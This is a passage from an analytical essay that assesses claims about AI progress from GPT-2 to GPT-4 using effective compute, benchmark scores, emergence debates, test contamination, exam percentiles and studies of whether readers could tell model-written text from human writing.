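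Other critics accept effective compute as a measure but think it becomes unreliable over many orders of magnitude (OOMs). An algorithmic improvement may help only with particular abilities, or depend on high-quality text that runs out in larger training runs. If only gains of about 1.5 times a year hold up at larger scales, algorithms contributed about 0.6 OOMs before GPT-4 finished pretraining, and the total is 4.3 OOMs.

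*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* avoids the problem by putting post-training in a separate category of changes that are "not really quantifiable as efficiency". InstructGPT shows that a small model with human feedback can match a much larger one without it on some tasks but not others. Efficiency gains are normally measured by this kind of match, so post-training gains can be counted that way only on some tasks.

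Defenders of effective compute admit that it is imprecise. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calls the concepts involved "inherently fuzzy, but nevertheless useful" and uses them to estimate that the compute needed to pretrain a model as good as GPT-3 has since fallen 170-fold. Such a claim can be tested by training the new model and counting the FLOP. The post also warns against treating the separate contributions as causes, because researchers need a lot of computing to find better methods, and some of the efficiency gains might never have happened without the growth in compute.

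A better defence would be that effective compute predicts performance on tests not used to estimate it. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a rule of thumb of roughly one standard deviation of human scores per OOM, with large error bars. On exams where the spread of human scores is known, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. The post finds similar steps between three of OpenAI's later reasoning models on programming and maths contests.

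The exam evidence is one comparison between two models whose compute is undisclosed. The later models improved largely through reinforcement learning, so their extra compute differs in kind from the pretraining compute in the total above. Aschenbrenner adds that benchmark scores also rise steadily with compute, and that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". This is weaker support than it sounds, because anyone who can choose the graph afterwards can find a steady trend in many sets of scores.

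The rule of thumb also covers only the top of the range, because it needs a test on which both models score among human test-takers. Aschenbrenner says GPT-2 could barely count to five, so it was probably too weak for any of these exams.

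## What did benchmarks record from GPT-2 to GPT-4?

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, scores on standard tests rose from near chance to near perfect. Four of the tests allow a rough comparison of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Most of the gain came with GPT-3 on two of them and with GPT-4 on the other two. OpenAI's papers don't report scores for all three models on any standard test, so this comparison uses a stand-in for GPT-2.

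A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In a zero-shot test, the model sees only the question. In a few-shot test, the prompt also contains some solved questions. A fine-tuned model has had extra training on similar questions before the test. A score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these methods the testers used.

The table covers nine tests:

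- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.
- HellaSwag asks for the best of four endings to a story or a set of instructions.
- WinoGrande asks which of two things an ambiguous word refers to.
- ARC Challenge consists of harder multiple-choice questions from school science exams.
- DROP asks questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic, and gives partial credit.
- MMLU has about 16,000 four-option questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.
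- GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems.
- MATH consists of problems from high-school competitions.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions, which must pass automatic tests.

Most of the scores come from OpenAI's papers on its own models. The GPT-3 scores for the last four tests come from the papers that introduced those tests: *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). A dash means that none of these papers has a score.

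| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3's 1.3-billion-parameter version | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 52.7%, zero-shot | 63.6%, zero-shot | 76.2%, zero-shot; 86.4%, 15 examples | – |
| HellaSwag | – | 54.9%, 20 examples | 79.3%, 20 examples | 95.3%, 10 examples |
| WinoGrande | – | 59.1%, 50 examples | 77.7%, 50 examples | 87.5%, 5 examples |
| ARC Challenge | – | 36.7%, 50 examples | 51.5%, 50 examples | 96.3%, 25 examples |
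| DROP | – | 25.6, 20 examples | 36.5, 20 examples | 80.9, 3 examples |
| MMLU | – | – | 43.9%, 5 examples | 86.4%, 5 examples |
| GSM8K | – | – | about 33%, fine-tuned | 92.0%, 5 examples with reasoning |
| MATH | 6.9%, fine-tuned | – | 5.2%, few-shot | about 50%, method not stated |
| HumanEval | – | – | 0%, zero-shot | 67.0%, zero-shot |

OpenAI measured these GPT-4 scores on the base model, so they mostly leave out the gains from post-training. The exception is MATH, which is missing from OpenAI's benchmark table, and its figure of about 50% comes from Situational Awareness.

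The MATH row also shows how much the method affects scores. GPT-2 scored higher than the far larger GPT-3 because the testers fine-tuned GPT-2 but gave GPT-3 only a few examples.

### A stand-in for GPT-2

GPT-2 has few scores because most of these tests came out after it. HellaSwag and WinoGrande appeared later in 2019, MMLU in 2020, and the maths and programming tests in 2021.

The smaller versions of GPT-3 help fill the gap. The version with 1.3 billion parameters is slightly smaller than GPT-2 and has nearly the same design. Training it took about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is between Epoch AI's current and older estimates for GPT-2.

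The two models also did about equally well on LAMBADA when GPT-2's answers were filtered. Radford and colleagues noticed that most of GPT-2's wrong answers were reasonable ways to continue the passage but could not end the sentence. Filtering out very common words, which rarely end a passage, raised its score from 52.7% to 63.2%.

The stand-in did somewhat better than GPT-2 on other tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older and easier test similar to WinoGrande, it scored 76.9% and GPT-2 scored 70.7%. On Natural Questions, which consists of factual questions people had typed into Google, it answered 9.7% correctly and GPT-2 answered 4.1%. OpenAI had included Wikipedia in GPT-3's training text but removed it from GPT-2's, which probably explains part of the difference in factual knowledge. GPT-2's true starting scores are therefore probably a little lower than the stand-in's.

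OpenAI gave a few of the same tests to both GPT-2 and the full GPT-3. On one of them, Natural Questions, GPT-3 answered 29.9% of the questions correctly. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the score rose from 55 for GPT-2 to 81.5 for GPT-3 without examples in the prompt. People score about 89. On French-to-English translation, the score rose from 11.5 to 39.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

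GPT-2's translation score is surprising because its training text contained only 10 megabytes of French, left over after Radford and colleagues tried to remove all non-English pages. GPT-4 performed much better in languages other than English. OpenAI machine-translated MMLU into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 scored higher than any earlier model had in English.

### Floors and ceilings

A test can't distinguish two models if both are guessing or both get nearly everything right. These floor and ceiling effects explain why few tests separate GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

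MMLU was too hard to measure progress among the smaller GPT-3 models. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that the versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored around that. GPT-2 is smaller than any of them and would almost certainly have done no better. On HellaSwag, by contrast, scores rose from 54.9% for the version with 1.3 billion parameters to 71.3% for the 13-billion version, which took ten times the compute to train.

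GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, close to the human score of 95.6%. Any later model could gain at most 4.7 points, however much better it was, and errors in the questions can make the real maximum lower than 100%.

A model's maths score can depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 92% on GSM8K but 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems.

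A test that separates all three models needs some questions that GPT-2 can answer and many that GPT-4 can't. DROP comes closest in the table, with scores of 25.6, 36.5 and 80.9. Most test designers write questions for the models of their own time, so the questions cover a narrower range of difficulty.

Nearly all of these tests are now at their ceiling. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini scored 93% on MMLU and 99% on HumanEval. *Situational Awareness* described MATH as basically solved in 2024, with scores above 90%. Harder replacements also tend to reach their ceiling quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) noted that most benchmarks do so within years or even months of release.

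### How the scoring rule changes the jump

Measured in percentage points, the table gives two different histories:

| Test | Stand-in for GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 24 points | 16 points |
| WinoGrande | 19 points | 10 points |
| ARC Challenge | 15 points | 45 points |
| DROP | 11 points | 44 points |

Physical compute grew by about two orders of magnitude in each step, so these differences come from the tests and from how OpenAI used them. The ARC Challenge figures are the least comparable. For GPT-3, OpenAI calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and took the most probable one. For GPT-4, it put all the options in the prompt and asked for the letter of the answer. The newer format is closer to how a person takes the test and may well be easier, so some of the 45 points may come from it.

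Percentage points also understate gains near the top of the scale. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while raising it from 90% to 95% removes half of them. On HellaSwag, the odds of a right answer were about 1.2 to 1 for the stand-in, 3.8 to 1 for GPT-3 and 20 to 1 for GPT-4. The odds roughly tripled in the first step and rose about fivefold in the second, even though the second step was smaller in percentage points.

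The scoring rule matters even more when an answer takes many steps. Suppose that a maths problem takes ten steps, that one mistake spoils the answer, and that mistakes are independent of one another. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets the whole problem right with probability p^10. Suppose also that p rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole problem |
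|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy on each step rises evenly, but accuracy on the whole problem is close to zero in the first two rows and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 problems, the two smallest models would probably each score 0 or 1, so a tester would see no progress between them and then what looks like a sudden breakthrough in the last two rows.

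### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have disagreed about whether large models gain abilities in this sudden way or only seem to. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples, including MMLU and arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, while the 175-billion-parameter version almost always got them right.

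Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produces most of these jumps. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly. The other gives credit only if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than every other option. Under this second rule, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 5% to 30% still gets no credit if a wrong option has 40%.

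They then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters or tokens in its answer would have to change to make it correct, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also generated more test questions, which showed that the smaller models did slightly better than chance even under the strict scoring rule. Finally, they deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

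Wei and colleagues had already recognized that exact matching could make gradual gains look sudden. They thought this was only part of the explanation, because jumps also appear on classification tests, where the answer has only one step. Schaeffer and colleagues' second scoring rule applies to many of those tests, and it hides gradual changes in probability in much the same way.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) identifies a different cause for the sudden jumps. Newer models have often been trained on more text that resembles the test, so they are better prepared to give the kind of answer it requires. When the researchers gave every model the same training on a task before testing it, the jumps gradually disappeared, including some that the choice of scoring rule could not explain.

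GPT-3 solved 0% of the coding problems in HumanEval and GPT-4 solved 67%. GPT-3's zero came partly from its training text, so the jump overstates how suddenly the ability appeared. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4%, because its developers had included a lot of code in its training text.

OpenAI's own forecast for GPT-4 is good evidence that smooth measures can predict performance. Its engineers took each HumanEval problem, let models of different sizes attempt it many times, and recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that worked. They then averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and found that it followed a power law:

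−(average log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The curve is smooth over about six orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. They were close for every group of problems except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This formula is consistent with a sudden jump in the pass rate itself. If the left-hand side halves with each tenfold increase in compute, from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the pass rate for a single problem rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%.

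However, OpenAI fitted the formula only to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once. It set aside the 15 hardest problems. The forecast therefore applies to abilities that the small models already had in a weak form. It can't settle Wei and colleagues' claim that larger models gain some abilities that smaller ones lack completely.

Smooth and strict measures are both useful for judging the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Smooth measures are better for forecasting because small models already show the trend. Strict measures are closer to what users care about, since a program that is nearly right usually doesn't run. A figure such as "0% to 67%" describes how useful the model became but exaggerates how abruptly it improved.

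### Did the models see the answers in advance?

All three models learned from web pages, some of which contain test questions. A model that has memorised the answers will score higher than it would on unseen questions of the same difficulty. OpenAI checked for this with each model, using different methods and with mixed success.

Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text for eight-word runs that also appeared in the tests. On average, they found 3.2% of the runs in the common language-modelling tests, less than the 5.9% that those tests share with their own official training sets. Removing every LAMBADA question with any overlap lowered GPT-2's score from 63.2% to 62.9%. Only one of the 273 Winograd questions appeared in the training text in a context that gave away the answer.

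GPT-3 had a more serious problem because its training text contained test questions. OpenAI tried to delete them before training, but a bug left many in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI instead made a "clean" version of each test by dropping every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. This removed more than half of the questions from a quarter of the tests.

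Most scores barely changed on the clean versions of the tests. GPT-3's LAMBADA score changed by less than half a point, even though a good part of that test was in the training text. GPT-3 lost 2.6% on Winograd, where OpenAI found 132 of the questions in the training text, and about 3 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. For the reading tests it flagged most heavily, including DROP, OpenAI found the passages in the training text but not the questions and answers.

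These checks are reassuring but not conclusive. The clean questions might be easier than the rest, which would hide the effect of memorisation. A search for exact runs of words also misses paraphrased or translated questions.

OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training text and dropped that test from its report. It deliberately included part of GSM8K's official training set in the pretraining text, which gave GPT-4 practice on the same kind of problem without leaking the test itself. OpenAI also prompted GPT-4 to reason in steps. GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% on GSM8K, 35 points below GPT-4, and some of that gap probably comes from these differences in training and prompting.

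An outside test suggests that GPT-4 had not simply memorised GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems in the same style for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, but GPT-4 did about as well as on the originals.

### Putting many models on one scale

Each test covers only part of the range, so some researchers combine many tests into a single index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which currently combines 41 benchmarks. It uses a method from school testing for comparing students who took different exams.

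Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, a model has to gain about 13 points on the index. The same gain in score takes about 35 points on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

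Epoch AI estimates all three numbers together from the scores it has collected. Models that took several tests connect the easy tests to the hard ones. For example, GPT-4 took two maths tests, GSM8K and the Mock AIME, and GPT-5 took the Mock AIME and FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, so the Mock AIME links GSM8K to FrontierMath. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

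The index does not measure GPT-2 directly. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and LAMBADA is the only test in GPT-2's paper that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to build the scale. GPT-3's paper has nine such tests, so GPT-3 could qualify. But the table Epoch AI published to help readers interpret the index begins in February 2023 and includes neither GPT-3 nor GPT-3.5. It covers models with scores on three maths tests. Epoch AI's staff explained in replies under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that they prioritise testing the most advanced models, so coverage of smaller ones is less complete.

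LLaMA-65B, which Meta released a few weeks before GPT-4, is the closest model in the table to a GPT-4 predecessor. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens using about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, not quite twice GPT-3's compute. It scores 111.7 on the index, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.7. This 14-point gap probably understates the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because Meta had two and a half more years of research to draw on than OpenAI had for GPT-3.

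The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 122.2, so small differences on the index may reflect which tests each version took as much as real changes in ability.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since then, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

The relationship between compute and capability gives a rough estimate of where GPT-2 would score. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's LLaMA families, each trained with a single recipe. On average, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of about 9 points on today's scale, with a range of 6 to 11 across the families. GPT-4 had roughly 5.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, which implies a gain of 33 to 55 points and would put GPT-2 between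 70 and 93. This only converts the compute estimate into points, so it isn't independent evidence of how much capability grew.

Even measured scores depend on the index's assumptions. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ and objects that these equal intervals come from the statistical model. Replacing the logistic curve with a different one would change the distances between AI models, even with the same benchmark scores.

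Ho, Denain and colleagues also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's models do better on a programming test than their overall score predicts, and worse on a test of recognising places in images. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Still, the scale correlates well with the length of task that models can complete (R² = 0.85), which wasn't part of the data used to build it, so it measures more than skill at taking tests.

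## Is "preschooler to smart high-schooler" a fair description of the gain?

Aschenbrenner's comparison puts GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the right order of usefulness, but none of them had the abilities of a child of any single age. GPT-2 could name the author of *On the Origin of Species*, but a small version of it lost count in a list of animals. GPT-4 earned the top mark on nine college-level exams for high-school students, but did no better than random guessing on a maths contest for students in tenth grade and below.

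### How Aschenbrenner chose the ages

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compared each model to a child of the age at which its abilities would be impressive. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could sometimes write a half-coherent paragraph or answer a simple factual question. He likened GPT-3 to an elementary schooler because it could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic, use a made-up word in a new sentence and write simple marketing copy for businesses. He likened GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler because it could write and debug fairly sophisticated code, solve competition maths problems and beat most high-school students on their own exams.

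He called such comparisons "difficult and flawed" but still thought this one informative. He also used it to say that the models progressed about three times as fast as a child develops. A child takes about 13 years to go from age four to seventeen, and the models took four years.

Aschenbrenner's claim that GPT-2 could barely count to five is the weaker of his two examples of its limitations. It comes from Janelle Shane, who writes about the odd things AI models produce. She prompted GPT-2 for a numbered list of ten favourite animals, and it numbered the first five correctly, went back to 3, 4 and 5, and stopped after eight items. But Shane was using the smallest version of GPT-2, which has less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. In another list, from her post *GPT-2*, the numbers run correctly from 13 to 25 before skipping 26 and 28. The unicorn story that Aschenbrenner offers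 as an example of GPT-2 at its most impressive came from the full model, so his preschooler comparison is based on output from two models of very different sizes.

His second example, summarising news articles, does concern the full model. OpenAI scored its summaries by how many words and phrases they shared with a reference summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article and 31.6 for the article's first three sentences. GPT-2's summaries looked plausible but often got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed.

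### How OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams

The evidence for the high-school label is much better than for the preschooler label. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent official exams and on practice exams from study books, without training it specifically for them. For multiple-choice sections, OpenAI put solved questions from a similar exam in the prompt, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. OpenAI usually adjusted its method on one version of an exam and ran a different version once for the final score. Contractors with relevant marking experience graded the formal essays.

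A minority of the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. GPT-4 was given the images in multiple-choice questions, whereas GPT-3.5 got only a note that an image was missing. Without images, GPT-4 scored one point lower on only two of the 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which follow college-level courses taught in high schools.

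OpenAI converted most scores to percentiles using the latest published results for each exam. AP exams have only five possible marks, so each mark covers a wide range of percentiles. About 15% of students get a 5 in AP Biology, for example, so a 5 could fall anywhere from the 85th percentile to the top.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT maths (college admissions) | 590 of 800 (70th percentile) | 700 (89th) |
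| SAT reading and writing | 670 of 800 (87th) | 710 (93rd) |
| AP Biology | 4 of 5 (62nd to 85th) | 5 (85th to 100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0 to 7th) | 4 (43rd to 59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 (8th to 22nd) |
| AMC 10 (maths contest) | 36 of 150 (10th to 19th) | 30 (6th to 12th) |
| AMC 12 (the same contest for older students) | 30 of 150 (4th to 8th) | 60 (45th to 66th) |
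| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 260 (below 5th) | rating 392 (below 5th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 (90th) |

Across the 15 AP exams, GPT-4 averaged 4.3 and GPT-3.5 averaged 3.3. GPT-4 scored higher on nine and the same on the other six. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high-schoolers on everything from AP exams to the SAT. That is probably true if he meant all high-schoolers, since many never take an AP course. Among the students who took the exams, GPT-4 was about average in calculus and in the bottom quarter in English literature.

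The maths results are harder to match to a single age. GPT-4 got about half the problems on MATH right. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like maths got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. But GPT-4's AMC 10 score was equivalent to five right answers out of 25, the average from guessing among five options. It scored twice as high on the AMC 12, which is for older students. Luck may explain part of that gap, since each test has only 25 questions, but a smart high-schooler would rarely do so badly on the easier one.

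OpenAI's exam scores start with GPT-3.5, which was already much better than the original GPT-3. So the labels "preschooler" and "elementary schooler" are based on examples of the models' writing, chosen partly because they impressed people.

### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI's best-known exam result for GPT-4 was a score of 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted that score for the sake of argument and asked how many people it would beat. OpenAI put it at about the 90th percentile but did not document how it got that figure, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles.

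The claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam most likely comes from a chart of Illinois results for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at that percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for instance, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were repeating it. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

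Even the July exam includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of test takers nationally and tend to score lower. Martínez therefore used official averages to estimate the scores of first-time takers, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, and calculated what share of them GPT-4 would outscore. He then repeated the calculation for only those who passed.

| People compared with GPT-4 | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
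|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract gives the 48th percentile for the whole exam among those who passed.)

Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half and got the same score as OpenAI, 158 out of 200. He was less confident in the essay score of 140 because of how the graders had marked the essays. GPT-4's low marks in AP English are another reason to doubt that it wrote like a top law graduate.

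None of this puts GPT-4 below a smart high-schooler. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. Even on Martínez's strictest comparison, GPT-4 did about as well as the typical person who passed, and most of those people have been to law school. But he warned that the exam overstates how good a lawyer GPT-4 would be, because people take it without books while GPT-4 had learned from a huge body of text, and because the questions differ from a lawyer's daily work.

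### Caplan's bet

The economist Bryan Caplan ran a smaller test outside OpenAI's control. He gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn 2022 labour economics course, and it scored 31 out of 100 (*ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*). He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, $500 that AI would not soon do much better. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet*, Barnett would win if an AI of his choice got an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterms by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each.

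Three months later, a reader ran the same midterm on GPT-4. It scored 73, an A, and would have placed fourth in the class, according to Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what particular economists had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on a question about how a licensing rule affects mechanics' wages, which needed only basic supply and demand. The exam asked for "true" or "false" before the explanation, and a reader pointed out that this left GPT-4 no room to reason before answering.

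Caplan wondered whether his blog post about the exam was in GPT-4's training data, so he gave GPT-4 an exam for a new course with no earlier exams. It got the highest score in the class, as he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

Caplan marked these exams himself, but he had money and a perfect betting record at stake, so any bias probably worked against GPT-4. *Situational Awareness* says he lost the bet, but that was premature, because GPT-4 had two As and the terms required five. Caplan did not concede after the first A, though he gave himself only a 10–15% chance of winning. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said it was reasonable to forecast that he would lose. His results also suggest that "high-schooler" was too low a label for GPT-4 in economics, since these were university exams.

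### Why one age does not fit

GPT-2 could produce facts that no preschooler knows. It correctly answered that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* and that Mark Shuttleworth founded the software project Ubuntu. Even the smallest version listed a razorbill, a seabird, among its favourite animals. It got few of the trivia questions right, but the questions were hard for adults too. One of its developers, who had thought he was good at trivia, got 17 out of 100.

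GPT-4 lacked some abilities that children have. OpenAI reported that it did not learn from experience, sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its other abilities, and could too readily accept obviously false statements. A child can learn a rule on Monday and use it on Tuesday, but GPT-4 had no memory that carried over from one conversation to the next.

Critics of Situational Awareness say the main flaw in the analogy is that its scale starts with a few of a child's skills and ends with nearly all of an adult's. A preschooler can learn to use new tools, play a sport and get along with other children, and over twenty years can become an AI researcher. Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-4 could do any of that learning on its own, yet Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers at the end of his progression to learn from experience. The critics add that people with PhDs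 are often no more intelligent than they were in high school and have only learned more.

Aschenbrenner answers that GPT-4 mostly had the raw intelligence but lacked the memory, tools and time to think that it needed to use it. Critics reply that the age comparisons then describe hypothetical models, since any failure can be blamed on something missing. METR's tests give him some support, because post-training, tools and better prompts raised GPT-4's score a lot. But missing tools do not easily explain why GPT-4 did worse on the AMC 10 than on the harder AMC 12, since OpenAI tested it the same way on both.

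In an informal test, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a five-year-old questions published by the psychologist Gary Marcus that had tripped up OpenAI's models. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%, according to Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* on Astral Codex Ten. That would put GPT-3 slightly below the elementary schooler Aschenbrenner compared it to. But one child is a very small sample, and Marcus had picked questions to expose the models' weaknesses, so the test probably understates GPT-3's general ability.

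### What survives

The ranking of the models is much easier to defend than the ages assigned to them. Even Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer a given question correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which critics find trivial tasks that a model fails, a bigger model solves them, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones. If each model avoids most of its predecessor's mistakes, the ranking holds even if every model still makes some errors that a child would not.

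The models also became more useful. GPT-2 was mostly a curiosity, GPT-3 could write marketing copy, and Aschenbrenner used GPT-4 every day to write code and revise drafts. The gains in usefulness could be smaller than exam results suggest, though. In OpenAI's blind comparison of answers to 5,214 user prompts, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but much less dramatic than the jump from the 10th percentile to the 90th on the bar exam.

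A ranking gives the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them. Aschenbrenner needs the size too, because he predicts a second jump as large as the first.

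## Could people tell the models' writing from human writing?

Readers could sometimes recognise short passages by GPT-2, but with GPT-3 they did no better than guessing. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested both models on the same task, and untrained readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine wrote the text 57.9% of the time for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. Tests of GPT-4 mostly used live conversation instead, and judges took it for a person about half the time when it had a good prompt.

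These experiments measure the quality of a model's writing, which benchmarks barely measure. If half the passages come from people and half from a machine, the natural limit is 50% accuracy, which is what a reader who can't tell them apart will get. Scores near that limit are easy to misread, because a reader who recognises a share r of the passages and guesses the rest gets r + (1 − r)/2 of them right. An accuracy of 57.9% therefore means recognising only about 16% of the passages.

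Some researchers asked people whether a text was credible, and others asked who wrote it. These are different questions, because a reader can believe a news story and still suspect that a machine wrote it. When OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, it asked people which answer they preferred.

### Did readers believe GPT-2's news stories?

OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions of GPT-2 and used their findings when deciding whether to release those versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes two surveys by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain.

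In the first survey, GPT-2 continued a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Kreps and McCain generated about 20 continuations with each of three versions of the model and kept the three or four most readable. About 500 people took the survey for each version. About 66% of readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with about 75% for the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions, which was statistically similar to the real article. One story from the 774-million version scored higher than the original.

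The selection of stories mattered a great deal. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the survey imitated a propagandist with decent English and some spare time, so the researchers dropped stories with bad grammar, factual errors or changes of subject. One rejected story switched to recipes for Easter cake. Some errors got through anyway. One story shown to readers, written by the smallest of the three versions, said that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, was the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

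The second survey had no human editor. A program deleted advertisements and similar debris from 300 stories per version, and 200 people per version each read one story. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest version to the largest, and the gap between the top two was not statistically significant. However, 19 of the largest version's 200 readers gave their story full marks, compared with 14 of the middle version's.

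Accuracy varied more between the models than believability did, but believability mattered more because readers tended to explain mistakes away. Many complained that they couldn't follow the story's logic, and one noticed that it described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected that it was fake news. None suggested that a machine had written it, but they weren't asked, and in 2019 the possibility may not have occurred to them.

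Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in the published version of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, concluded that people are largely incapable of distinguishing AI-generated text from human text. The credibility question in their first survey can't support so strong a conclusion. The survey is also a poor measure of the jump to GPT-4, because GPT-2 with a human editor had already matched the real article on credibility, which left a better model little room to improve.

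### How length and sampling change the result

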